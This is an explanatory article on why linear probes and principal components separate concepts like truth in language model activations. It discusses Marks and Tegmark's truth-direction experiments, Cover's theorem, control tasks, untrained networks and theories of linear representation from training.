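# Why linear probes and principal components separate concepts so well in language model activations

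## What is observed, and how it is measured

A large language model is a neural network trained on a large amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. To make each prediction, it computes long lists of numbers that can be used to separate text by meaning. For example, if a researcher runs a few hundred true statements and a few hundred false ones through a model, a very simple classifier can often use these numbers to tell the two groups apart almost without error. A two-dimensional plot of the same numbers, made without using the true and false labels, often shows two clusters as well.

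Linear probes and principal components are both older than today's models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) mentions Elman's use of principal components on a small recurrent network in 1991, and many studies between 2016 and 2019 that fitted classifiers to internal states to look for grammar and meaning. It adds that researchers still have to think carefully about what they can conclude from finding information in a network. No one has settled why the methods work as well as they do, either. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) describes the mechanism that separates true from false statements as unclear, and offers a toy model of one way the separation could arise.

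### Activations and contrasting texts

Nearly all the models studied are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. Each token starts as a vector, a list of numbers, and each layer computes another vector and adds it to a running sum called the residual stream. An activation is the value of the residual stream at one token and one layer. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, each activation has 4,096 numbers. The model has 32 layers, so a 20-token sentence yields 640 activations.

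Researchers record an activation by running text through the model and saving the vector at a chosen layer and token. In these models, the activation at a token can reflect only that token and earlier ones, so researchers tend to use the last token or the closing full stop, by which point the model has processed the whole statement.

The texts come in two groups that ideally differ only in the concept. Researchers usually write them from a template such as "The city of X is in Y", filled once with the right country and once with a wrong one. They label each true text 1 and each false text 0. If any other difference between the texts correlates with the label, a classifier can use that difference instead of the concept.

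### Probes, directions and scores

A linear probe multiplies each coordinate of an activation $x$ by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. In symbols, it computes

$$s(x) = w \cdot x + b$$

and answers "true" when $s(x) > 0$. The weights $w$ form a direction in activation space, and the places where $s(x) = 0$ form a flat boundary across it. Two groups are linearly separable if some flat boundary divides them without error. The most common way to find $w$ and $b$ is logistic regression, which turns the score into a probability, $1/(1+e^{-s(x)})$, and adjusts the weights until the correct labels come out as probable as possible.

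A cheaper direction needs no fitting beyond two averages. The mean difference is $\delta = \mu_+ - \mu_-$, the vector from the average false activation to the average true one. It takes no account of how the activations spread inside each class. The within-class covariance $\Sigma$, a matrix, records that spread, and the corrected vector $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ is the discriminant direction, which goes back to Fisher in 1936. For any direction $w$, the quantity

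$$d' = \frac{|w \cdot \delta|}{\sqrt{w^{T}\Sigma w}}$$

gives the distance between the class means in units of the within-class standard deviation.

Principal component analysis (PCA) does not use the labels. It computes the covariance of all $n$ activations, $C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_k (x_k - \bar{x})(x_k - \bar{x})^{T}$, and finds the unit vector $v$ that maximizes the variance $v^{T}Cv$. This vector is the first principal component, PC1. The second, PC2, is the direction with the most variance among those perpendicular to PC1. The usual plots place each text by its coordinates on PC1 and PC2 and use the labels only to colour the dots.

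A two-dimensional example shows how these directions can differ. Suppose four false statements have activations (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and four true ones have (8, 3), (2, −3), (6, −1) and (4, 1). The class averages are (0, 0) and (5, 0), so the mean difference is (5, 0), and a probe along it uses only the first coordinate. With a threshold halfway between the averages, at 2.5, it misclassifies two of the eight statements, the false one at (3, 3) and the true one at (2, −3). But within each class, the two coordinates tend to rise and fall together. The covariance matrix has 5 on its diagonal and 4 off it, and correcting for it changes the direction to (5, −4). The true statements now score 28, 22, 34 and 16 and the false ones 3, −3, 9 and −9, so any threshold between 9 and 16 separates them.

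| Direction | Correct, threshold halfway | AUROC | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, (5, 0) | 6 of 8 | 0.94 | 2.24 |
| Discriminant, (5, −4) | 8 of 8 | 1.00 | 3.73 |
| PC1, about (0.90, 0.44) | 6 of 8 | 0.94 | 1.57 |

The AUROC in the table is the probability that a random true statement scores above a random false one. It doesn't depend on a threshold, and chance level is 0.5. Along the mean difference, the true statement scores higher in 15 of the 16 possible true-false pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.94.

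All these scores are computed on the same eight points used to find the directions. This is a weakness because a probe with thousands of weights can fit almost any labels, even meaningless ones, on a few hundred texts. Researchers therefore fit the probe on some of the texts and report held-out accuracy, the share of the remaining texts that it classifies correctly. A harder test is to apply the probe to texts on another topic or in another form.

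### The study that set the puzzle

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used these methods to test whether a language model has a single representation of truth that spans different topics and sentence forms. The final version, published at COLM 2024, covers Meta's LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

The main datasets each follow one template. One has 1,496 statements that a city is in a country, and another has 354 that translate a Spanish word. A third has 1,980 statements that one number is larger than another, and a fourth has 1,980 that one number is smaller. Other datasets negate the city and Spanish statements with "not", or join two city statements with "and" or "or". Three messier collections from earlier work, the largest with 31,960 statements, served as extra tests. The false city statements drew their countries with the same frequencies as the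 true ones, so a statement ending in "China" was no more likely to be true than any other.

Because a language model predicts text, "true" on these datasets might just mean "probable". For the plain city statements, the correlation between truth and the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the text was 0.85, and for the Spanish ones it was 0.95. For the negated versions it was −0.63 and −0.89, because after "The city of Paris is not in" the model still assigns the highest probability to France, which makes the statement false. Marks and Tegmark also built a control set of 10,000 non-factual passages, each ending in either the most likely token or the hundredth most likely.

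The Geometry of Truth used an experiment to choose which activations to study. The model was given a prompt ending with the false claim that Chicago is in Canada. Its activations were then replaced, one at a time, with activations saved from the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago, and the experiment measured how far each swap moved the answer from FALSE towards TRUE. Swaps had an effect over the city name, over the statement's last word and full stop, and at the very end of the prompt, where the model was about to answer. The paper hypothesizes that the second of these groups stores the statement's truth value. For the 13-billion-parameter model, it uses the layer 15 activations at the full stop.

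In the principal component plots of the template datasets, true and false statements separated on PC1 and PC2 for the two larger models. In the paper's first version, Marks and Tegmark reported that removing the leading components from the older LLaMA-13B's activations left essentially nothing for a linear probe to use. The clear separation in the plots depended on clean data, however. In some of the messier datasets, the leading components followed sentence structure, and when Marks and Tegmark used activations from the last word instead of the full stop, the points sometimes clustered by that word, with all the "China" sentences together.

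The directions also differed between some datasets. In the 13-billion-parameter model, at layer 12, the axis separating true from false city statements was roughly at right angles to the axis for their negations. True and false "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated along opposite directions in that model, but along a common direction in the 70-billion-parameter model. Marks and Tegmark considered three possible explanations. The model might have no truth direction, only directions for features such as number size or the association of a city with its country. It might store the truth of different kinds of statements, such as negations and comparisons, separately. Or it might store truth together with other features that correlate positively with truth on one dataset and negatively on another. They favoured the last explanation. If it is correct, a probe fitted on statements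 and their opposites together should do better, because the misleading feature cancels out.

In the transfer tests, Marks and Tegmark trained each probe on a random 80% of its training set and tested it on the remaining 20% or on whole datasets it had never seen. Adding opposite statements to the training set improved accuracy on other datasets. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, probes trained only on number comparisons classified more than 95% of the Spanish translation statements correctly, whichever fitting method was used. Probes trained on the likely/unlikely control set did worse than chance on datasets where truth and probability diverge. These results are hard to explain if the truth-trained probes detect only plausible text. They don't establish that the probes detect truth, however, because all the statements are simple and uncontroversial. As Marks and Tegmark concede,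 the probes could equally well be detecting what is commonly believed.

### Moving the activations

Next came interventions. Marks and Tegmark put a Spanish translation at the end of a prompt that asked for TRUE or FALSE, and while the model ran they added a probe's direction to the activations at the end of the statement. They scaled the direction so that, by the probe's own reckoning, it carried the average false statement to the average true one. If $PD$ is the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE), with plus and minus for true and false statements and a star for the runs with the intervention, the effect is

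$$\mathrm{NIE} = \frac{PD^{-}_{*} - PD^{-}}{PD^{+} - PD^{-}}$$

A value of 0 means the intervention had no effect, and 1 means the model called false statements true as confidently as it did true statements. The same formula, with true and false swapped, measures the effect of subtracting the direction from true statements.

In the 13-billion-parameter model, the mean difference from the city statements scored 0.77 (false to true) and 0.90 (true to false). Logistic regression on the same data scored 0.13 and 0.19, although the two probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well. Marks and Tegmark had expected such a gap. If truth lies along one direction and an unrelated feature lies along another that is not perpendicular to it, logistic regression tilts away from the truth direction to avoid interference from the other feature, as (5, 0) became (5, −4) in the toy case. They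 proved that for bell-shaped classes with equal covariance, logistic regression finds the discriminant direction. On their account, the untilted direction is closer to the feature itself, although the tilted one sorts statements better.

Part of the mean difference's lead may come from the length of its vector rather than its direction, because the scaling rule gives the mean difference its full length and every other direction a shorter vector (3.9 against 5 in the toy case). The lead mostly vanished in the 70-billion-parameter model, where the mean difference from the city data scored 0.58 and 0.89 and logistic regression scored 0.55 and 0.99. The paper does not explain two other odd results. The mean difference from the likely/unlikely set made a poor truth probe, yet its interventions scored 0.70 and 0.54 in the 13-billion-parameter model. Adding "smaller than" statements to the "larger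 than" set made probes more accurate on the Spanish statements but weakened interventions in the same model, from 0.71 and 0.79 to 0.26 and 0.53. In these cases at least, how well a direction classified statements was a poor guide to how well it changed the model's output.

### Newer models, broader concepts

The LLaMA-2 experiments are now dated, and they cover one model family and one concept. In *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) ran a broader survey of 11 models, from the smallest GPT-2 of 2019 to a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model of January 2025. They ran up to 20,000 abstracts of scientific papers from each of six fields through the models. For each of the 15 pairs of fields, they looked for a flat boundary with no errors, using a support vector machine, a linear classifier that seeks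 the widest gap between two groups.

In the 24-billion-parameter Mistral and Llama 3.1 8B, all 15 pairs were separable at the best layers. Most of the other recent models separated all but one pair, computer science and electrical engineering. The two smallest GPT-2 models separated no pair perfectly, though their average accuracy was about 97%. Separation generally improved towards the last layers. When Saglam and colleagues removed much of the vocabulary by masking rare words, most pairs stayed highly separable until the masking threshold reached 50 to 60%, but the computer science and electrical engineering pair lost its separability at 10%.

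These results are for the points used to fit the boundary, not for held-out data. Two fields with fewer than 4,000 abstracts were excluded, because when there are fewer texts than dimensions, a perfect boundary exists regardless of what the texts are about. The same exam questions with and without a one-sentence instruction to think step by step were separable more often than the scientific fields were. A consistent difference of about 15 tokens can therefore be enough for separation.

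### Readable, stored, used

Reports of such findings tend to conflate three claims. A concept is *readable* if a linear probe can recover it from activations on texts the probe has not seen. It is *stored* as a direction if the model itself encodes it that way, so that a change in the concept shifts the activation along roughly the same vector across contexts. The model *uses* the direction if later layers depend on it, so that moving an activation along it changes the output as expected for that concept.

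The phrase "linearly represents" has a weak sense, that some linear probe classifies the concept accurately, and a strong sense, that the model has a feature for the concept and keeps it along a direction. High held-out accuracy establishes only the weak sense, since a probe can reach the right answer through something else, such as the association between Beijing and China. Whether the model uses the direction is a separate question. Saglam and colleagues added the difference between two class averages to a model's activations and reliably got step-by-step answers without asking for them. When they tried the same method on harmful and harmless requests, whose activations were also well separated, the model produced gibberish in preliminary runs.

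The strong sense is close to the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) takes the popular form of the hypothesis from a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues, which says that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Lee and colleagues point out that this could mean all features, a claim that already has counterexamples, or only some, which is very hard to refute. They also describe a three-part version by Park and colleagues, in which all pairs of texts differing only in the concept share a subspace, a linear probe can measure the concept, and adding a vector can change it. These parts correspond roughly to stored, readable and used. Lee and colleagues argue that no such claim is well defined until someone specifies the model, layer, feature and dataset. One of their examples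 is a small model that had learned the board game Othello. Linear probes for "black or white piece" were 62 to 75% accurate, while probes for "my piece or yours" reached 99% on the same network.

Researchers have three main explanations for why linear probes and principal components separate concepts so well. First, activations have thousands of dimensions, which makes it easy to find a flat boundary between two groups of points, whatever the points mean. Second, training may arrange concepts along directions because this helps the model predict the next token. Third, a probe may instead detect features that accompany the concept in the chosen texts or arise as a side effect of other computations, in which case the model need not store the concept itself.

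## The view that high dimension makes separation easy

The simplest of the three explanations does not involve the model's training. If a probe has enough weights to separate the statements under almost any labelling, it may separate true from false perfectly just because the activations have many dimensions, whatever the model computes about truth.

### How many points a flat boundary can split

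Thomas Cover worked out in 1965 how far this goes. Take $N$ points in $d$ dimensions and label each one with a coin toss. Cover's theorem gives the probability that some flat boundary through the origin has all the heads on one side and all the tails on the other. In the form that Mehlig (2019) gives in *Artifical Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes, it is

$$P(N,d) = \frac{1}{2^{N-1}}\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{N-1}{k}$$

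when $N$ is larger than $d$, and exactly 1 otherwise. The points must be in general position, which rules out coincidences such as three points in a plane lying on one line.

The proof adds the points one at a time. Suppose some boundary separates a given labelling of the first $N-1$ points. If a boundary that does this can also pass through the new point, tilting it slightly puts the point on either side, so the point can take both labels; otherwise it can take only one. Forcing the boundary through a given point removes one dimension, so $C(N-1,d-1)$ of the earlier labellings allow both labels. The number of separable labellings is therefore $C(N,d) = C(N-1,d) + C(N-1,d-1)$, and applying this rule repeatedly gives the formula.

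A probe's threshold means its boundary doesn't have to pass through the origin, which has the same effect as adding one dimension. For example, a straight line can produce 14 of the 16 possible labellings of a square's four corners, failing only on the two in which every pair of adjacent corners has different labels. The formula gives the same share, 7/8, with $N = 4$ and $d = 3$, where $d$ counts the square's two dimensions plus one for the threshold.

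A flat boundary can separate the points under every labelling when there are no more points than dimensions, and under half of the labellings when there are twice as many points as dimensions. In high dimensions, the share of separable labellings falls abruptly from nearly all to nearly none as the number of points passes twice the number of dimensions. Activations in LLaMA-2-13B have 5,120 dimensions, so 10,000 points are separable under about 99% of labellings and 10,500 points under fewer than 1%.

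Marks and Tegmark's city statements and their negations total 2,992, and 80% of them makes a training set of about 2,400. This is less than half the number of dimensions, so a perfect boundary exists for each of the $2^{2400}$ ways to label the training statements. One of these labellings follows truth, another follows whether the city's name has an even number of letters, and nearly all the rest follow nothing anyone could describe. Finding a perfect boundary on the training statements is therefore no evidence about truth.

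By the same reasoning, Saglam and colleagues' cut-off of 4,000 abstracts per field is rather low. Two fields with the full 20,000 abstracts each supply 40,000 points, far too many for a boundary to separate the fields by chance in a few thousand dimensions. But two fields just above the cut-off would supply about 8,000 points, and in the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B, a boundary can separate the two groups in about 98% of the ways to divide 8,000 points in two.

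### One point against the rest

Later results seem to allow even more points to be separated. Gorban and Tyukin (2017) proved in *Stochastic Separation Theorems* that if 2.7 million points are drawn at random from a ball in 100 dimensions, there is a more than 99% chance that each point can be separated from all the others by its own flat boundary. Cover's theorem gives a limit of about 200 points in 100 dimensions.

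The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of separation. *Blessing of dimensionality* (Gorban and Tyukin, 2018) defines both. One is the usual separation of two classes. The other applies to a single set of points, which is called "linearly separable" if, for each point, some boundary separates it from all the others. The stochastic separation theorems concern the second kind. They involve 2.7 million boundaries, one for each point, and don't guarantee that any single boundary can divide the points into two large groups. Cover's theorem shows that, with so many points in 100 dimensions, a boundary that separates two randomly chosen halves practically never exists.

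Isolating one point is easy because of how volume behaves in high dimensions. Nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its surface. Choose one random point, and place a boundary at right angles to the line from the centre to that point, at a distance $r$ from the centre of a ball of radius 1. The cap beyond the boundary holds at most a share $\frac{1}{2}(1-r^2)^{n/2}$ of the volume in $n$ dimensions. For $n = 100$ and $r = 1/\sqrt{2}$, this share is less than one part in $10^{15}$, so the cap is very unlikely to catch any of the other points. With this choice of $r$, Gorban and Tyukin showed that $M$ points are all separable from one another, except with probability $\vartheta$, as long as

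$$M^2 < \tfrac{2}{3}\,\vartheta\, 2^{n/2}$$

The permitted number of points therefore grows exponentially with the dimension, while in Cover's theorem it grows only in proportion to it.

The theorems are intended for repairing errors in AI systems. If a system mishandles one input, an engineer can attach a linear detector for that input and leave the rest of the system alone. Grechuk, Gorban and Tyukin (2020), in *General stochastic separation theorems with optimal bounds*, treat both isolated errors and small clusters of them. They relax the assumption that the points are independent, but still require a distribution without heavy tails and without much probability packed into a small volume. They also stress that the relevant dimension is that of the data, since points along a line are one-dimensional however many coordinates they have. For language models, the theorems make it plausible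 that a linear detector could pick out one statement among millions, but they don't explain why a single direction would separate a thousand true statements from a thousand false ones.

### Random labels on new texts

Cover's theorem applies only to the points used to find the boundary. Suppose a researcher labels 3,000 statements by coin toss, fits a probe to 2,400 of them and tests it on the other 600. In 5,120 dimensions the probe can fit the training labels perfectly. But the test labels are independent of everything used to fit the probe, so its expected accuracy on them is 50% in any number of dimensions. With 600 test statements, the result will fall between 46% and 54% about 95 times in 100. High dimension can't by itself produce a score like the 95% that Marks and Tegmark's number-comparison probes reached on Spanish translations.

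Hong and Quan (2026) ran a control of this kind in *To See or To Please*, a study of vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They gave each model 1,000 questions, once with the proper image and once with a black one, and fitted a linear probe at every layer to tell the two conditions apart. At the best layer, held-out accuracy was at least 99% in all nine models. For three of the models, they then randomly gave half of the proper-image activations one label and half the other, and fitted the same kind of probe. Average held-out accuracy across layers was 48.6%, 48.5% and 47.8%, and no layer of any model exceeded 53%. With 1,000 examples and a single random assignment of labels, accuracy can easily differ from 50% by a point or two.

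Hong and Quan's random-label control doesn't demonstrate the contrast between a perfect training score and a chance test score. They first reduced the activations to 128 principal components, so each probe had far fewer dimensions than its 800 training examples and could not have fitted the random labels perfectly even in training. The coin-toss argument makes the held-out result predictable regardless. Hong and Quan also present the control as an answer to the worry that any two input distributions might be separable, but a random split of one set of activations can't settle that, because both halves come from the same distribution. Two groups of inputs that differ consistently in some trivial way could still be separable on new examples, as Saglam and colleagues' exam questions were with and without an added instruction.

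### Control tasks and repeated words

An older control seems at first to contradict the coin-toss argument. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018 that predates the transformers in use today. The real task was part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe assigns each word in a sentence one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it fixed, so that a word like "dog" had the same meaningless tag in every sentence. They called the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

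$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A linear probe tagged 97.2% of held-out words correctly on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A neural network with one small hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points.

The control scores are well above chance, even though the tags are random and the sentences are new, because the words repeat. Hewitt and Liang drew one random tag for each word in the vocabulary, so a probe trained on "dog" can give the right tag whenever it can identify "dog" from an activation. If each occurrence of a word had a separately drawn random tag, the score would fall to chance. The highest possible score is the share of test words that also occur in the training text, plus lucky guesses on the rest. A control score of 71.2% therefore measures how well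 a linear probe can identify words and memorize an arbitrary tag for each one.

This kind of memorization depends on how much freedom the probe has. When Hewitt and Liang restricted the linear probe's weight matrix to rank 10, so that it could use only ten combinations of the activation's coordinates, control accuracy dropped to 64.0% while part-of-speech accuracy stayed at 97.0%. A few dimensions held most of the information the probe needed for part-of-speech tagging, and the rest mainly helped it memorize words. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that high dimension explains the probe's accuracy on the real task.

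The same risk exists in true/false datasets. A probe could learn an arbitrary label for each country and apply it to new city statements that end in the same country. Marks and Tegmark's balanced choice of countries prevents a probe from using this shortcut to predict truth.

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, measured selectivity on 25 models, from BERT (2018) to Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted probes for the inflection of a word in a sentence, such as plural or past tense, and for its dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked". For the controls, they gave each distinct word form a random label. Inflection probes on English text were about 90 to 100% accurate throughout the layers, with a selectivity of roughly 40 to 60 points across models and languages. Dictionary-form probes were 80 to 100% accurate in the early layers of the English models, but their selectivity was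 close to zero.

Li and Subramani conclude that the second result comes mostly from surface correlations, but the design of the control makes a low selectivity score likely anyway. A probe can find the dictionary form of "walked" mostly by memorizing the label for that word, which is exactly what the control task requires. For inflection, thousands of words share each category, so a probe can learn what they have in common. A low selectivity score therefore means that the probe could have succeeded by memorizing words, but it doesn't show that the activations lack the property. Like Hewitt and Liang, Li and Subramani found linear probes more selective on average than small neural networks.

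### Many weak cues

A stronger form of the view does apply to new texts. Suppose no single coordinate of the activation separates true from false statements well, but many differ slightly between the two. A probe adds up all the coordinates, so these slight differences can accumulate faster than the noise.

Take 1,000 coordinates that vary independently. Each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in both classes, and its average is 0.1 higher for true statements than for false ones. On one coordinate, the gap between a random true statement and a random false one has an average of 0.1 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$. If $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $z$, then

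$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{0.1}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.53$$

which is barely better than guessing. Now add up all the coordinates. The two class averages are $1{,}000 \times 0.1 = 100$ apart, while the standard deviation of the sum is only $\sqrt{1{,}000} \approx 31.6$, because independent noise partly cancels. This gives

$$d' = \frac{100}{31.6} \approx 3.16, \qquad \mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{3.16}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.987$$

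A threshold halfway between the averages lies 1.58 standard deviations from each of them, so the best possible accuracy is $\Phi(1.58)$, or 94%.

A real probe has to estimate its weights from examples. Suppose a researcher fits a mean-difference probe on $n$ examples, half true and half false. The average of $n/2$ examples has a variance of $2/n$ on each coordinate, so the difference between two such averages has a variance of $4/n$. The estimated direction is $\hat{w} = \delta + e$, where $\delta$ is the true mean difference and $e$ is this estimation error. The error makes the vector longer but, on average, doesn't point along $\delta$. With $d$ coordinates, the separation on new examples is about

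$$d'_{\text{new}} = \frac{\hat{w}\cdot\delta}{|\hat{w}|} \approx \frac{|\delta|^2}{\sqrt{|\delta|^2 + 4d/n}}$$

In the example, $|\delta|^2 = 1{,}000 \times 0.1^2 = 10$. With 200 examples, the error term $4d/n$ is 20, so $d'_{\text{new}} = 10/\sqrt{30} \approx 1.83$ and held-out accuracy is $\Phi(0.91)$, about 82%. With 2,000 examples, the error term is 2, so $d'_{\text{new}} = 10/\sqrt{12} \approx 2.89$ and held-out accuracy is $\Phi(1.44)$, about 93%.

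On the training examples, the two class averages are $|\hat{w}|$ apart along the fitted direction, because $\hat{w}$ includes the estimation error as well as the true difference $\delta$. Training accuracy is therefore about $\Phi(|\hat{w}|/2)$. If the labels are random, $\delta$ is zero and only the error term is left, but training accuracy can still be high.

| Examples | Labels | Training accuracy | Held-out accuracy |
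|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | real | 99.7% | 82% |
| 200 | random | 99% | 50% |
| 2,000 | real | 96% | 93% |
| 2,000 | random | 76% | 50% |

With 200 examples, the training scores for real and random labels are almost the same, and only new examples reveal the difference.

In this example, extra dimensions help only if they carry information. With 4,000 coordinates all shifted by 0.1, a probe fitted on 200 examples reaches about 97% accuracy on new ones, up from 82% with the original 1,000. Adding 4,000 coordinates of pure noise to the original 1,000 instead lowers accuracy to about 68%, because the fitted probe then has errors in five times as many coordinates. Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev (2025), in *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment*, found that probes for positive and negative emotion did better on held-out emotions in models wider than about 2,000 dimensions. However,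 the wider models were also larger overall and came from different families, so width may not be the cause.

The assumption of independence is also doing a lot of work. Suppose every pair of the 1,000 coordinates has a correlation of just 0.01, and the shared noise pushes them all in the same direction as the shift. The best possible separation becomes

$$d' = \sqrt{\frac{1{,}000 \times 0.1^2}{1 + 999 \times 0.01}} \approx 0.95$$

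and the best possible accuracy drops from 94% to about 68%. Adding more coordinates of the same kind hardly helps, since $d'$ can never exceed 1. Shared noise in other directions is less harmful, because the discriminant direction can cancel some of it, as it did in the eight-statement example. So the thousands of coordinates in a residual stream don't amount to thousands of separate pieces of evidence. How much they add up to depends on the within-class covariance.

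If the noise is independent and equal in all coordinates, the coordinate axes are arbitrary, and a researcher can rotate them until one points along $\delta$. The classes are 3.16 standard deviations apart on that axis and don't differ on the other 999. A thousand weak cues and one strong feature can therefore produce the same cloud of points, and no measurement made on those points alone, including a probe's accuracy, can show which one produced them.

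Testing a probe on different texts is more informative. If a probe succeeded by adding up many small accidents of wording in one template, those accidents should help it little in another. Marks and Tegmark found that probes trained on number comparisons also worked on Spanish translations, which is evidence against this version of the view. The probes could still have relied on weak cues that both kinds of statement share.

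### Networks without training

If high dimension were enough, an untrained network should do nearly as well as a trained one. *Random Embeddings and Linear Regression Can Predict Protein Function* (Lu, Lu and Moses, 2021) compared three trained networks with copies that had random weights. Each network turns a protein's amino acid sequence into a vector, and a linear model uses that vector to predict a measured property such as brightness. On six datasets of protein mutations and two sets of measurements on a fluorescent protein, the random copies did about as well as the trained networks, one of which had taken 23.5 days to train on 1,024 graphics processors. In harder fluorescence tests, replacing the network with a plain table of which amino acid sits at each position gave better results than all three trained networks.

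Lu and colleagues also varied the width of a simple random network from 2 to 2,048 dimensions. They measured its performance by the rank correlation between predicted and measured values on held-out proteins, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no relation. In repeated random splits of the data, the correlation rose with width from −0.02 to 0.58 for rhodopsins, a family of light-sensitive proteins, and from 0.03 to 0.72 for enzymes that break down plastic.

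Lu and colleagues attribute these gains to Cover's theorem, but a more likely reason is that the sequence already contains most of what the linear model needs, and a wider random network loses less of it. The theorem is about fitting the training data, and the scores are for held-out proteins. The gains also don't match the theorem's threshold. The enzyme data had 160 training sequences, and the correlation had already reached 0.70 at 16 dimensions, far too few for a perfect fit. The correlation didn't jump once the number of dimensions passed 160 and a perfect fit became possible.

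The same can happen with text. Lu and colleagues cite earlier work in which untrained networks were strong baselines for sentiment analysis and for GLUE, a collection of language tests. The sentiment of a review depends heavily on which words it contains, such as "awful", and a random network can preserve that information for the probe. Truth in the city statements should be much harder to detect. Neither the city nor the country alone predicts the label, and an untrained network's weights contain no information about which city is in which country, so a linear probe should stay near chance on cities outside its training set. Proteins are a distant comparison for this, though. A LLaMA-2 model with shuffled weights, discussed below under the by-products view, is a closer one.

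## The view that training lays concepts out linearly

Training might lead a network to put true and false statements on opposite sides of a flat boundary, though there is no reason to expect this from random weights. Almost every part of a transformer that uses the residual stream starts by taking weighted sums of the stream's coordinates. If later layers' computations depend on whether a statement is true, it helps to store that information where a weighted sum can recover it, and a linear probe can then recover it too.

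### Parts that read through weighted sums

The last layer of a transformer multiplies the residual stream by a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. Each row is a direction, and its dot product with the activation is the token's score. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. Attention heads, which copy information from one token to another, also multiply activations by matrices. The remaining layers are MLPs, small neural networks that compute weighted sums of their inputs before applying a nonlinear function.

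*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022), the source of the popular form of the linear representation hypothesis, argues that directions are the natural format for storing information. A neuron in the next layer can respond in one step to a feature that has its own direction, whereas the model needs extra layers to decode a feature stored nonlinearly. The paper presents this efficiency argument as an intuition, not a proof.

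Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, turn the intuition into a theorem. They assume that each layer adds its output to the residual stream, that attention heads and the output layer read the stream through linear maps, and that the same weights apply at every token. They call a feature communicable if it has the same value in at least two contexts and a linear map can recover that value. They prove that the part of the activation relevant to such a feature lies in the same subspace in every context. In the proof, an attention head or the output layer reads the feature by computing $w \cdot h$, where $h$ is the activation and $w$ comes from the trained weights. Two activations with the same $w \cdot h$ can differ only at right angles to $w$, and $w$ is the same in every context.

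The definition of a communicable feature already includes linear readability, so the theorem explains only why a probe would find a feature that a later layer reads linearly. It doesn't show that a model has to pass on truth, or any other concept, in that way. A model could instead store several pieces of information separately and combine them only when computing the answer. Real transformers also normalize the residual stream before each read, a nonlinear step that the theorem's assumptions leave out.

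Saurez and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, with an MLP in place of the usual linear output layer. The model reached about 95% accuracy on validation data, but a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. In runs with other random starting weights, the model arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded. So a network can solve the task without making the answer linearly readable, at least when its output layer doesn't require it. One small arithmetic task can't show how often this would happen in models trained on language.

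### From next-token odds to parallel directions

In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) derive linear concepts from the training objective. They model language as a set of yes/no concepts, such as "royal" and "female". Each possible next token stands for one full combination of values, so "queen" is royal and female. A context fixes some concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes "royal" but not "female". The language model gives each context $x$ a vector $f(x)$ and each token $y$ a vector $g(y)$, and predicts

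$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{f(x)\cdot g(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{f(x)\cdot g(y')}}$$

The denominator is the same for every token, so it cancels when one compares two tokens in the same context:

$$\ln\frac{p(\text{queen}\mid x)}{p(\text{king}\mid x)} = f(x)\cdot\big(g(\text{queen}) - g(\text{king})\big)$$

Suppose the odds of a female word over its male counterpart are the same in every context that leaves sex open. Then $g(\text{queen}) - g(\text{king})$ and $g(\text{woman}) - g(\text{man})$ have the same dot product with each of those context vectors. The two differences are therefore the same vector within the space that the context vectors span, and this vector is the direction for "female".

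The condition holds if the concepts are statistically independent in the training data. Real text routinely violates this independence. For example, "she" is more likely after a sentence about a nurse than after one about a bricklayer. Jiang and colleagues therefore add an argument about gradient descent, the procedure that repeatedly adjusts a model's weights to reduce its prediction error.

Some contexts determine the value of a concept, so tokens with the wrong value should get a probability of zero. The softmax can only approach zero, by making the dot products larger and larger, so training keeps changing the vectors to fit these cases long after the model has learned the others. Let $w_1$ be the vector of a context that requires "female", $w_0$ the vector of a context that requires "male", and $v$ the difference between the vectors of a female word and its male counterpart. Training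 has to make $w_1 \cdot v$ large and positive and $w_0 \cdot v$ large and negative, which is the same problem as fitting a linear classifier $v$ to two examples. Gradient descent on this kind of loss is known to converge to the direction with the widest margin. If $w_1$ and $w_0$ have the same length, that direction is $w_1 - w_0$. It is the same for "king" and "queen" as for "man" and "woman", so the differences for all pairs end up parallel.

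The proof covers a simplified version of training with only the two contexts that fix a single concept. Jiang and colleagues also ran simulations with three to seven concepts, random dependencies between them, and as many dimensions as concepts. The difference vectors for the same concept had an average cosine of 0.97 or higher, where 1 means parallel. Since the dependencies were random, the equal-odds condition can't explain this result in general, which suggests that gradient descent contributed.

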